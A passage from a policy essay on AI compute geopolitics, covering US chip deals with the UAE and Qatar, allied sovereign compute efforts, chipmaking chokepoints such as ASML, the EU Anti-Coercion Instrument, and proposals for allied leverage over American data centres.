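The rule also moved the Emirates into a favoured export group of mainly NATO members and other allies. The country is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Washington justified the change by citing the country's help in the war with Iran and its controls on sensitive technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also notes that the Emirates promised to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United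 States.

G42 has been making concessions for years. It removed Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and in February 2026 it built monitoring into its data centres to American specifications. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the company's leaders have begun discussing whether American firms might buy more than half of it, which would protect its access to chips after April 2027. If the sale goes through, the main Emirati holder of frontier compute will be majority American-owned.

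Qatar got a slightly larger local share. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Washington will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar by the end of 2028, of which 100,000 are for Qai, the national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centres run by American companies. The agreement includes rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. Even if each chip matched five H100s, Qai's share would equal a tenth of the compute Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

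The hosts do have some leverage. Sam Winter-Levy told Arab News, in *Oil to algorithms*, that Washington could limit or withdraw licences, but Gulf governments could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls the emerging relationship "asymmetric interdependence", because the United States wants the Gulf's help to expand quickly and the Gulf needs American technology. Seizure is a real threat to the companies that own the chips, but it is less useful as a lasting check on Washington, because the host would get no replacements when the chips aged and might struggle to run them without American engineers.

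People with very different politics see the deals as an extension of American power. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, compares the data centres to military bases, while Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) criticises Trump's approach as a way to enrich himself and entrench American firms. The Commerce Department said the Qatari deal "secures America's status as the world's leading SI power". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* compares four deals in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia and finds that American operational control and the host's sovereignty vary significantly between them.

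The agreement most clearly transfers power to the Emirati state. Its ministries and army have permission with no expiry date to buy advanced chips, although Washington can still restrict particular users and uses. The same rule lets them receive, without individual licences, some goods that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category meant partly to keep police equipment away from governments that abuse human rights. The part of the agreement that does most to spread compute therefore also strengthens an autocratic government at home.

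The two governments also might not fail independently. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee say that the Emirates' national security adviser backed an investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that at least ten policy decisions benefiting the country followed, including access to chips. They raise the possibility of "pay to play", though the timing alone cannot establish it. But a ruler with private ties to an American president would be a poor check on that president, however much compute Abu Dhabi hosted.

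The deals do little for fairness either, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are among the world's richest countries. Poorer countries might eventually rent capacity there, but Washington would help set the terms.

G42 appears to want some protection of its own. Less than three weeks after the July rule took effect, it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, "Frontier open models are essential" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). With open weights, G42 could keep running a capable model even if American developers withdrew theirs, as long as it could get the chips.

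## Allies building their own compute as insurance against Washington

America's allies want the kind of protection that G42 is looking for. Most want to stay in the alliance and keep using American AI, but with enough compute of their own that a decision in Washington couldn't shut down their hospitals, banks and ministries. In February, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that many countries were "hedging against the possibility that Washington will change the rules", restrict access or exploit their dependence (CNAS, 2026). Four months later, Washington cut off foreign access to two frontier models.

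An ally with its own compute might keep its services running under a hostile American president, but it couldn't stop that president from using frontier compute against Americans or anyone else. Even keeping services running is hard for a country to achieve alone. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from India's and the United Arab Emirates' experience that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI individually, but that together they can keep some real choice.

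### What an American order could still stop

A country can fully control its data centres without having any control over its chip supply, so it makes sense to look at each layer separately.

| Layer | What an American order could stop | What would be out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New deliveries, including chips made in Taiwan, and the designer's software updates | Chips already installed |
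| Data centres | Construction by American companies | A locally owned building with local power |
| Cloud operator | Any service that an American company runs | A local operator with its own staff and software |
| Model weights | Closed models, which stay on the developer's servers | Open weights that users have already downloaded |
| Running a model | Use of American cloud services to run it | A downloaded model on local chips |
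| Training a frontier model | The very large chip orders it needs, and American AI coding tools | Training smaller models on installed chips |
| Skilled people | American firms sharing controlled technology with foreign staff | Engineers going home to work |

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* points out that American control is strongest where an American company hosts the model and weakest once the technology and expertise have spread. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, takes account of both who runs a data centre and where it is. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels of assurance for public-sector purchases. The lowest requires only that the infrastructure be in the EU. The second requires evidence of independence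 from non-EU countries, and the third requires European ownership, control and staff. The highest requires control of the whole supply chain with no foreign interference, which would be very hard to show for a data centre full of American chips.

Two American announcements in November 2026 affected the first two layers. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which gives Washington some say over whom a foreign data centre may serve. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that buyers with American headquarters are exempt. An American cloud company in Singapore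 can therefore import chips without the licence that a Singaporean competitor would need.

The next day, Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and said his administration would block a proposed one in Finland. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he hadn't yet discussed the idea with his officials and gave no date or details. The tax would penalise the same American operators abroad that the rule favours. An ally deciding whether to invite American companies or build for itself could hardly plan around both.

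Congress may add a further control through the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). These checks would tell Washington more about hardware that allies had already bought, though they would not switch it off.

Woodward and Rogoyski warn that even open weights, which look like the safest layer, carry political risks. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group writing for 179 founders and companies objected, as did Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others. Since Washington could also stop cloud companies from offering such models, Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally and owning enough chips to run them. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, whose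 weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers. Many governments could afford 64 chips, but serving a whole country would take many such groups.

### What allies are building

Governments have announced far more compute than they have in operation. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index counts government-backed projects to build domestic AI capacity outside the United States and China. It listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions at its launch in April 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's authors. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) summarises the August update, which raised the total to 184 projects in 67 countries.

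Investment is much less evenly spread than projects. In the updated data in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds. Few countries outside the top ten have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they reflect countries' ambitions better than their actual capacity.

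In July 2026, for example, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing body, invited companies to bid to build up to seven large AI data centres, called AI gigafactories. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the public funding at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. Under the timetable in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), officials would choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites would open within 18 months. Most of the public money would come from the EU budget that begins in 2028.

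That timetable may already be slipping. In November the organisers moved one of the two bidding deadlines to February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Europe is unlikely to have a working gigafactory before the second half of 2028. For now it has 12 EuroHPC supercomputers, which researchers in many fields share.

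Private investors will also have to pay most of the cost. Based on the figures in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU would contribute at most €1 billion to each of the larger sites. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which is still a proposal, is meant to help by speeding up construction and steering public contracts towards European providers. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

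Britain has built more so far. Its public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) within a year of a January 2025 government plan, mostly because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The government has committed £2 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030, and separately plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

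South Korea has gone further with models. A consortium led by SK Telecom, with government funding, trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch and released its weights for anyone to use. According to CNAS, it trained for about 73 days on no more than 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb multiplies active parameters by tokens by six to estimate the computation used in training:

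6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

A.X K1 is a national model trained at a cost that many governments could afford, but it is far from the frontier. The Biden administration's short-lived licensing scheme set its threshold for controlling closed models at 10²⁶ operations, about 50 times as many as were used to train A.X K1.

South Korea plans a large expansion of its compute, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and companies. Japan's government promised more than ¥10 trillion of support by 2030, though this covers chip factories as well as AI. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of 2024 set aside C$2 billion, including up to C$700 million to help companies build data centres.

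Together, the EU and South Korea could have roughly as many AI chips as Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI plans for a single American cluster. That cluster, Colossus 2, has some 550,000 current-generation chips and is expanding towards a million. The EU would have 700,000 chips if it built all seven gigafactories with 100,000 each, the size it originally had in mind. South Korea's 260,000 would bring the total to 960,000.

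The gap in working capacity is much wider. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) estimates that 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts. At that rate, Colossus 2 needs about 1 gigawatt, or 200 times as much as Isambard-AI.

### Running a model without being able to train one

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. The hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance by half roughly every eight months, or by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

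Together these trends make it far cheaper to train a model that is a year behind than one that leads. Suppose last year's best model cost $100 million to train. This year's would cost about $350 million, while matching last year's would now cost about $35 million. A country willing to stay a year behind would pay about a tenth as much for training. These figures exclude the cost of experiments, staff and data, and a year's delay will matter more if AI progress speeds up.

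Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia could perhaps reach the frontier for about $500 billion over four years. This would include $275 billion to $300 billion for 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres, about $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion to keep the support of voters and local industries. Public and private funding for all the EU's gigafactories is about a fifteenth of that total. The coalition would also have to rent American AI coding agents until it had its own, and Washington could deny it the agents or the chips.

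He is scathing about cheaper versions. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the most powerful models, a model that trails them by some months is not good enough, and if it doesn't, allies would do better to buy American ones. This leaves out interruptions of a few weeks or months, the case that a hedge suits best. A ministry that lost its American model for three weeks would be much better off with last year's model than with none.

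How much better the strongest closed models are than Kimi K3 depends on the work. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran K3 through a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Defenders relying on K3 would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a frontier model, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a lot of routine security work, such as reading logs and deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model.

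Their strategy for dependent countries starts from this difference between running and training. Important organisations would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese. They would also keep an open-weight model ready on domestic computers and regularly practise switching to it. The computers would cost from tens of millions of dollars to the low hundreds of millions, and adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. A country would spend tens of millions more each year on testing models and training people to run them. Small states could share some of these costs.

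Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that allies negotiate with Washington for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. Britain can afford every domestic item on the list, but they think its remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic because it cannot buy guaranteed access to American frontier models on its own. The United States follows similar advice at home, where a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national-security agencies to use AI models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of important systems.

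### The Galileo precedent

Europe has taken out insurance against Washington before, in satellite navigation. The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the signal in a crisis after that. Russia revived its own system and China built one, but America's European allies also decided to pay for theirs, Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, then US deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object. The EU went ahead, and in 2004 it agreed with Washington on how to make Galileo and GPS compatible.

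Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from Galileo that even friends will duplicate a service they could be denied, because they never fully believe assurances. They think the problem is worse for AI, since private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors control the models. Galileo also suggests that a hedge need not damage an alliance, since most new phones now use signals from both GPS and Galileo, and Europe stayed in NATO throughout.

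Galileo was slow and expensive to build, however. The private consortium that was supposed to share the cost fell apart in 2007, leaving taxpayers to pay, and the first services began only in December 2016. The gigafactories also depend on private money. A navigation satellite remains useful for more than a decade, but an AI cluster falls behind within a few years, so Europe would have to keep paying to replace its clusters. Galileo also didn't make Europe entirely independent. The EU launched four Galileo satellites on American rockets in 2024, because Russian rockets had become unavailable after the invasion of Ukraine and Europe's own new rocket was late.

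### The case for deeper dependence

Some people think allies should spend their money on becoming indispensable to the United States. The US State Department announced a programme for this, called Pax Silica, in December 2025. Partners get access to American AI in exchange for what they contribute to the supply chain, such as chipmaking equipment, minerals, energy or capital. Fifteen countries had signed its declaration by mid-June 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, and Taiwan had endorsed the principles under a separate arrangement.

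Leicht gave a qualified defence of the idea in *Forging a Pax Silica*, soon after the announcement. He argued that shared values had failed to protect alliances from volatile politics, and that a future Democratic administration might also hesitate to export America's best AI for nothing in return. A deal in which each side needs something from the other would be more likely to survive a change of government. It would also suit what allies already do well, since persuading Germans to make industrial components with American AI should be easier than persuading them to fund a German rival to OpenAI.

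Leicht had doubts even then. Washington wants to bring home some of the industries it asks allies to contribute, so a partner might lose its bargaining power just as it became fully dependent. Washington had also reportedly stopped carrying out a technology deal with Britain to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy. He expected such deals to become harder to defend as AI grew from perhaps 1 per cent of an ally's economy towards 20 per cent.

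The June cut-off shook his confidence further. He wrote in *The Moonshot* that Washington had not seriously considered the effects on allies, and that "No interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration." He still favoured managing the dependence, mainly because he didn't believe governments would spend $500 billion on the alternative. In a July interview with Reed, he said that an ally that occupied a bottleneck in the supply chain would create "some minimal mutual dependency". He thought allies that neglected such bottlenecks to build their own models, or that shut out American ones, could end up with less influence.

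This is a good argument against spending everything on a national model, but a weak one against having a fallback. Washington can withdraw a model in a day, while an ally that withheld a component might need months to affect American AI. An ally with no alternative during those months would be under great pressure to give in first. A modest domestic reserve would therefore make mutual dependence more equal.

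Not every partner has a relationship of mutual dependence with the United States. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* distinguishes allies, which help to build the technology, from clients, which can buy chips and services only through transactional deals. Singapore's experience suggests that even useful partners have limited protection. It provides trusted logistics for Pax Silica, according to WITA, but its companies still came under the licence requirement in November.

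Washington may also make it harder to combine the two approaches. In August 2026 an American official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways", according to *Vae Victis* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Conduction. A draft letter to about three dozen partners, including the EU, warned, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing."

### Sovereign data centres full of Nvidia chips

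Most allied governments rely on American companies to build the compute that is meant to make them less dependent on the United States. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in its index. About 63 per cent of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. The true share is probably higher, because some governments do not disclose their suppliers. American technology is also common in the models. Of the 25 model projects that name the open-weight model they started from, 14 used one from Meta's Llama family.

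The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to make its hardware supply more secure, as CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports. But all three companies are American and must obey American export controls regardless of those letters. CNAS concludes that national data centres only move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another, and finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China avoiding that technology in the near term.

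Shifting an ally's dependence from rented models to chip supplies still has some value. A government that rents an American model can lose it overnight, while one that owns its chips and has stored a model's weights would lose capacity gradually. Suppose an ally's chips last five years, it has bought the same number each year, and Washington then stops all deliveries while American capacity doubles annually. After one year the ally would have 80 per cent of its chips, and its capacity relative to America's would have fallen to 40 per cent of what it was. After two years those figures would be 60 and 15 per cent, and after three they would be 40 and 5 per cent.

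Hospitals and ministries could get through several years like that, especially since more efficient models would let the remaining chips do more, but a company trying to train frontier models could not. Allied compute is therefore good insurance against an abrupt order that a court, an election or a change of mind soon reverses. It offers much less protection against an American government that stays hostile for a decade, which is the danger democratic backsliding presents.

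An ally could protect itself further by stockpiling chips or by paying local companies to design their own. Rebellions, a South Korean chip designer, belongs to the consortium behind A.X K1, although the consortium trained the model on Nvidia's hardware. An ally could also threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies. But for a coalition that wanted to reach the frontier, Leicht thinks the strongest asset might be Nvidia's wish for a wide range of customers, since the company has far more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. Europe would then depend on Nvidia's lobbying for protection against US government decisions.

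## Using allied chipmaking as leverage over the United States

Allies would depend less on Nvidia's goodwill if the US government needed their cooperation. American companies design the best AI chips, but they can't get new ones made without Dutch machines, Japanese materials, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, advises Europe to build on positions like these instead of trying to make every part of a chip itself. It calls this "sovereignty through indispensability". A country that controls a chokepoint has a say in other countries' export controls and can retaliate if someone cuts off its supplies.

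Sovereign compute would only help allies cope with a hostile American president. Control over chipmaking might help them restrain one.

### The steps that allies control

The Dutch company ASML has about 80 per cent of the market for lithography machines, which use light to print chip patterns onto silicon, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race*. It is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* explains that each EUV machine needs mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make and a laser from another German firm, Trumpf. Germany could therefore stop ASML from building these machines almost as easily as the Netherlands could stop it from exporting them.

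Japan supplies much of the equipment and materials that chip factories use alongside ASML's machines. Tokyo Electron makes most of the tools that apply and develop photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, an anonymous online compilation, puts Japan's share of high-end photoresist at about 75 per cent, but this figure is only a rough guide.

Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC and are packaged in Taiwan, where each processor is joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made roughly four-fifths of this memory in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest.

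No ally has tried to cut off the United States, so the times below are estimates based on how long each product takes to make and how long buyers can store it.

| What allies withhold | When it would bite | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | After a year or more, because existing machines keep printing | Nothing soon, though older machines can make somewhat weaker chips |
| Servicing of EUV machines | Weeks to months | Very little, because ASML's engineers learn the work by doing it |
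| Photoresist and other materials | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Other suppliers, after testing |
| Finished chips from Taiwan | Weeks | Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona factories, which lack the capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months | Micron, which would need years to expand and makes much of its memory in Asia |

Buyers can replace a restricted supply faster than the supplier expects. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, including photoresist. Korean companies found other sources, among them a part-Japanese venture in Belgium, and the Korean government paid local firms to develop substitutes. Korea's chip factories kept running, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. EUV machines would be much harder to replace than chemicals, but the controls gave Korea a lasting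 reason to buy less from Japan.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article in the journal *International Security*. They argued that global networks tend to develop hubs that most of the traffic passes through. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to monitor other countries (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples was SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send payment instructions. Washington obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001, and American and European pressure later led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

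Allied chipmakers have both kinds of power. According to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026), ASML says it can use remote telemetry to account for every EUV machine it has installed. There are also unconfirmed reports that ASML can remotely disable the machines at TSMC.

But allied chipmaking also depends on the United States. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source for its EUV machines, and another in San Jose makes tools that find defects in the printed silicon. ASML makes these machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and the chips inside them come from American companies using American design software. These connections bring ASML's machines under the foreign direct product rule.

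Washington can use the rule to forbid ASML to sell a machine to China, but not to make ASML sell one to TSMC or Intel. It could retaliate by withholding the light sources, but that would also stop the machines that American chip designers rely on. If the Dutch refused to supply the United States, Washington would have to apply other pressure, for example by cutting off Dutch access to chips or AI models, imposing tariffs or reducing military support.

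The United States seems to have already used its security support as leverage in chip negotiations. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that American negotiators brought support for Ukraine into talks about ASML's exports. Other chipmaking allies could face similar pressure, since South Korea and Japan host large American forces and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an invasion.

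The United States is also trying to move more of the supply chain inside its borders. By January 2025, its government had awarded $33.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to chip projects, and two months later TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. A factory there would still need ASML's machines and Japanese materials. But every advanced packaging line that opens in America reduces what Taiwan could withhold, so Taiwan's leverage is likely to shrink even if Taiwan never uses it.

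Using the leverage could make it shrink faster. *The Limits of Leverage* warns that using it might erode ASML's power, partly because ASML stays ahead by learning from the machines its customers run. Some American officials had a similar worry about US power. They told Dylan that if Washington applied the foreign direct product rule too aggressively, allies would design American parts out of their products.

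### What happened when Washington pressed the Dutch

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials to find out whether ASML had given the Netherlands any influence. The officials had negotiated between 2022 and 2024 over exports to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV.

There were some signs that the Netherlands had leverage over the United States. In October 2022 Washington restricted American equipment makers first, and an official publicly called this a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear costs too. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, but Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping machines to China until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 to 29 per cent in 2023.

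The interviews weakened this interpretation. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. When American officials learned how many machines were going to China, they complained, and The Hague revoked some of the licences. Washington also extended its own controls to less advanced ASML machines.

The Biden administration held back the foreign direct product rule, which one former American official called a "pistol on the table", mainly because it valued its alliances. No former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason, and several thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder.

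Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if the leading power can't replace its product, a cut-off would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power could survive retaliation for long enough to matter. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

This is the best evidence available on the question, but it comes from one dispute over sales to China, where the American rule works best. The Dutch never threatened to withhold anything from the United States, so the dispute shows only that American officials didn't fear this when nobody had threatened it. They might have taken an explicit threat more seriously, especially if several countries had made it together.

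The Dutch have not become bolder since. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If they refused, the bill would direct the US government to extend the foreign direct product rule to any machine with even one American component. Casteels notes that the Dutch government responded by sending a trade delegation to lobby against the bill.

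### Europe's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has a law for retaliating against economic pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to change a decision by the EU or one of its members. The EU can respond with tariffs, exclude foreign companies from public contracts, limit their access to its financial markets or restrict their intellectual property rights. It can also restrict exports, including those of goods already under export control, which seems to cover ASML's machines.

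The instrument's definition of coercion leaves out some of the cases that matter most here. It would probably not apply if Washington cut off access to an AI model because it feared misuse, without demanding anything from Europe. It also would not apply if an American president used AI to suppress opposition at home.

It is also slow, and could take about 15 months. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a complaint, and the member states' governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion is taking place. The Commission can normally take another six months to see whether talks succeed, and its measures may not take effect for up to three months after that. The EU could move faster in an emergency, but the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's best models lasted less than three weeks.

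At least 15 of the EU's 27 member states must agree that coercion has occurred. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, by the trade-policy research group GTPO, examined 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected only seven countries, so the victims always needed support from governments with less at stake. GTPO proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over retaliation.

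Even a majority might struggle to stop ASML's exports over Dutch objections. According to ECFR's *Instrument of control*, the law lets the EU impose export controls. But it leaves the division of powers between the EU and its members unchanged. In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman point out that national security remains a national responsibility, and they think both the United States and China can exploit the resulting divisions. Farrell and Newman likewise argued that a state needs suitable domestic institutions to use a hub as a weapon.

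Europe came closest to using the instrument against Washington in January 2026. Donald Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on eight European countries, which could rise to 25 per cent by June without a deal on Greenland (DW, 2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, planned to ask the EU to activate the instrument (Bloomberg, *Macron to Seek Use of EU Trade Tool*, 2026), but most member states were sceptical (Associated Press, 2026). The Dutch minister Ruben Brekelmans said that a trade war and an end to American support for Ukraine were not in Europe's interest (DutchNews.nl).

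Trump withdrew the threat, and the EU still hasn't used the instrument. Talk of retaliation may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else happening at the time. The retaliation discussed was also mostly about trade in general. No allied government appears to have publicly threatened to withhold chipmaking supplies from the United States.

Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. They cite an October 2026 deal, in which Beijing accepted a cap on hybrid car exports to Europe, as evidence that talks backed by credible leverage can work. But few European governments depend on China for their defence, as many do on the United States.

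### Why an early threat is worth more than a late one

Cutting off chip supplies prevents the United States from adding compute, but the chips already in American data centres keep running. The faster compute has been growing, the longer those chips would last.

Suppose American compute doubles every year and each chip works for five years. If purchases over the past five years were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, the United States now has 31. In the first year without deliveries, only the oldest unit wears out. If allies withhold only lithography machines, existing factories can still make 16 units a year. The table gives American compute as a multiple of its level when the stoppage starts.

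| Years since the stoppage | No stoppage | No new lithography machines | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 0.77 |

Under a Dutch ban on new machines, American compute would therefore still more than double in three years. A ban on chips would shrink it, but only by about a quarter. The AI running on the remaining chips would probably keep improving, because better algorithms bring a 2.8-fold gain each year.

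Whether this is enough to restrain Washington depends on how close the United States is to a decisive advantage. Suppose that such an advantage requires ten times today's effective compute, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. With normal deliveries, the number of chips would double each year and algorithms would improve 2.8-fold, so effective compute would grow 5.6-fold a year and reach the threshold in about 16 months. Without new chips it would take about 29 months, a delay of roughly a year. If the threshold were 100 times today's level, a complete stoppage would keep the United States from reaching it before its existing chips wore out. If existing chips were already enough, the allies would have no leverage of this kind.

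The calculation is crude. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a stoppage would probably slow their progress too. But the US government could stockpile chips if it saw a threat coming, or move chips from serving customers to research, perhaps starting with those that serve foreign customers.

Allies have the most leverage before the chips are installed, when the need to use it still looks remote. By the time everyone agreed that American democracy had failed, the chips might already be in place. Withholding new chips would do little to stop a president from using the installed ones against people in the United States.

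### Trading chips for access to frontier AI

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson proposes that middle powers use this leverage before it fades. They would keep helping the United States stay ahead of China, but only in return for access to the best American AI. Their companies would buy that AI on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. If Washington refused, the middle powers would send chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

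In Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, Umair Ghori argues that the Netherlands could gain leverage just by signalling that its controls on exports to China were conditional.

Allies could threaten to sell China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which would put at risk the compute lead that Washington most wants to protect. But the foreign direct product rule is strongest here, because it lets Washington prohibit those sales. A democratic ally would also have to persuade its voters to accept helping China build better AI. If the sales went ahead, they would give compute to an autocracy and shrink the lead that supporters of concentrating compute in allied countries rely on. For people who want to restrain a backsliding America without helping China, refusing to supply either country would be better, though ASML and TSMC would then lose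 most of their customers.

Davidson also considers what would happen if the United States accepted the bargain, used allied chips to build superintelligence and then cut the allies off, when it might no longer need them. He suggests that allies could demand "kill switches" on American data centres, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project. The allies could then destroy the data centres if Washington withdrew access. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

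A threat to destroy American data centres would cover installed chips as well as new ones, so it would solve the timing problem. It would also be extremely dangerous. Carrying it out could kill people and would probably count as an act of war, and the ally would have to be willing to start that war while relying on the American nuclear umbrella. Washington might not believe the ally would go through with it. If Washington did believe the threat, it would have a strong reason to disable the switches first, and each side might fear waiting too long.

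The trigger would also be hard to define. Few people would say the June 2026 cut-off justified blowing anything up. A longer interruption might start as a safety measure and become a permanent restriction without any clear breach. A hacker or a hostile government might also find a way to use the switches.

A reversible switch would be safer. For example, data centres might need a new code from several allied governments every few months and slow down without it. Allies could respond to a partial loss of access with a partial slowdown. But the United States would still have to let foreign governments disrupt computing that its hospitals and army use, and it could remove the controls once it was strong enough to ignore the allies' objections. It would have most reason to agree now, while it needs their chips, but governments are only beginning to ask for such controls.

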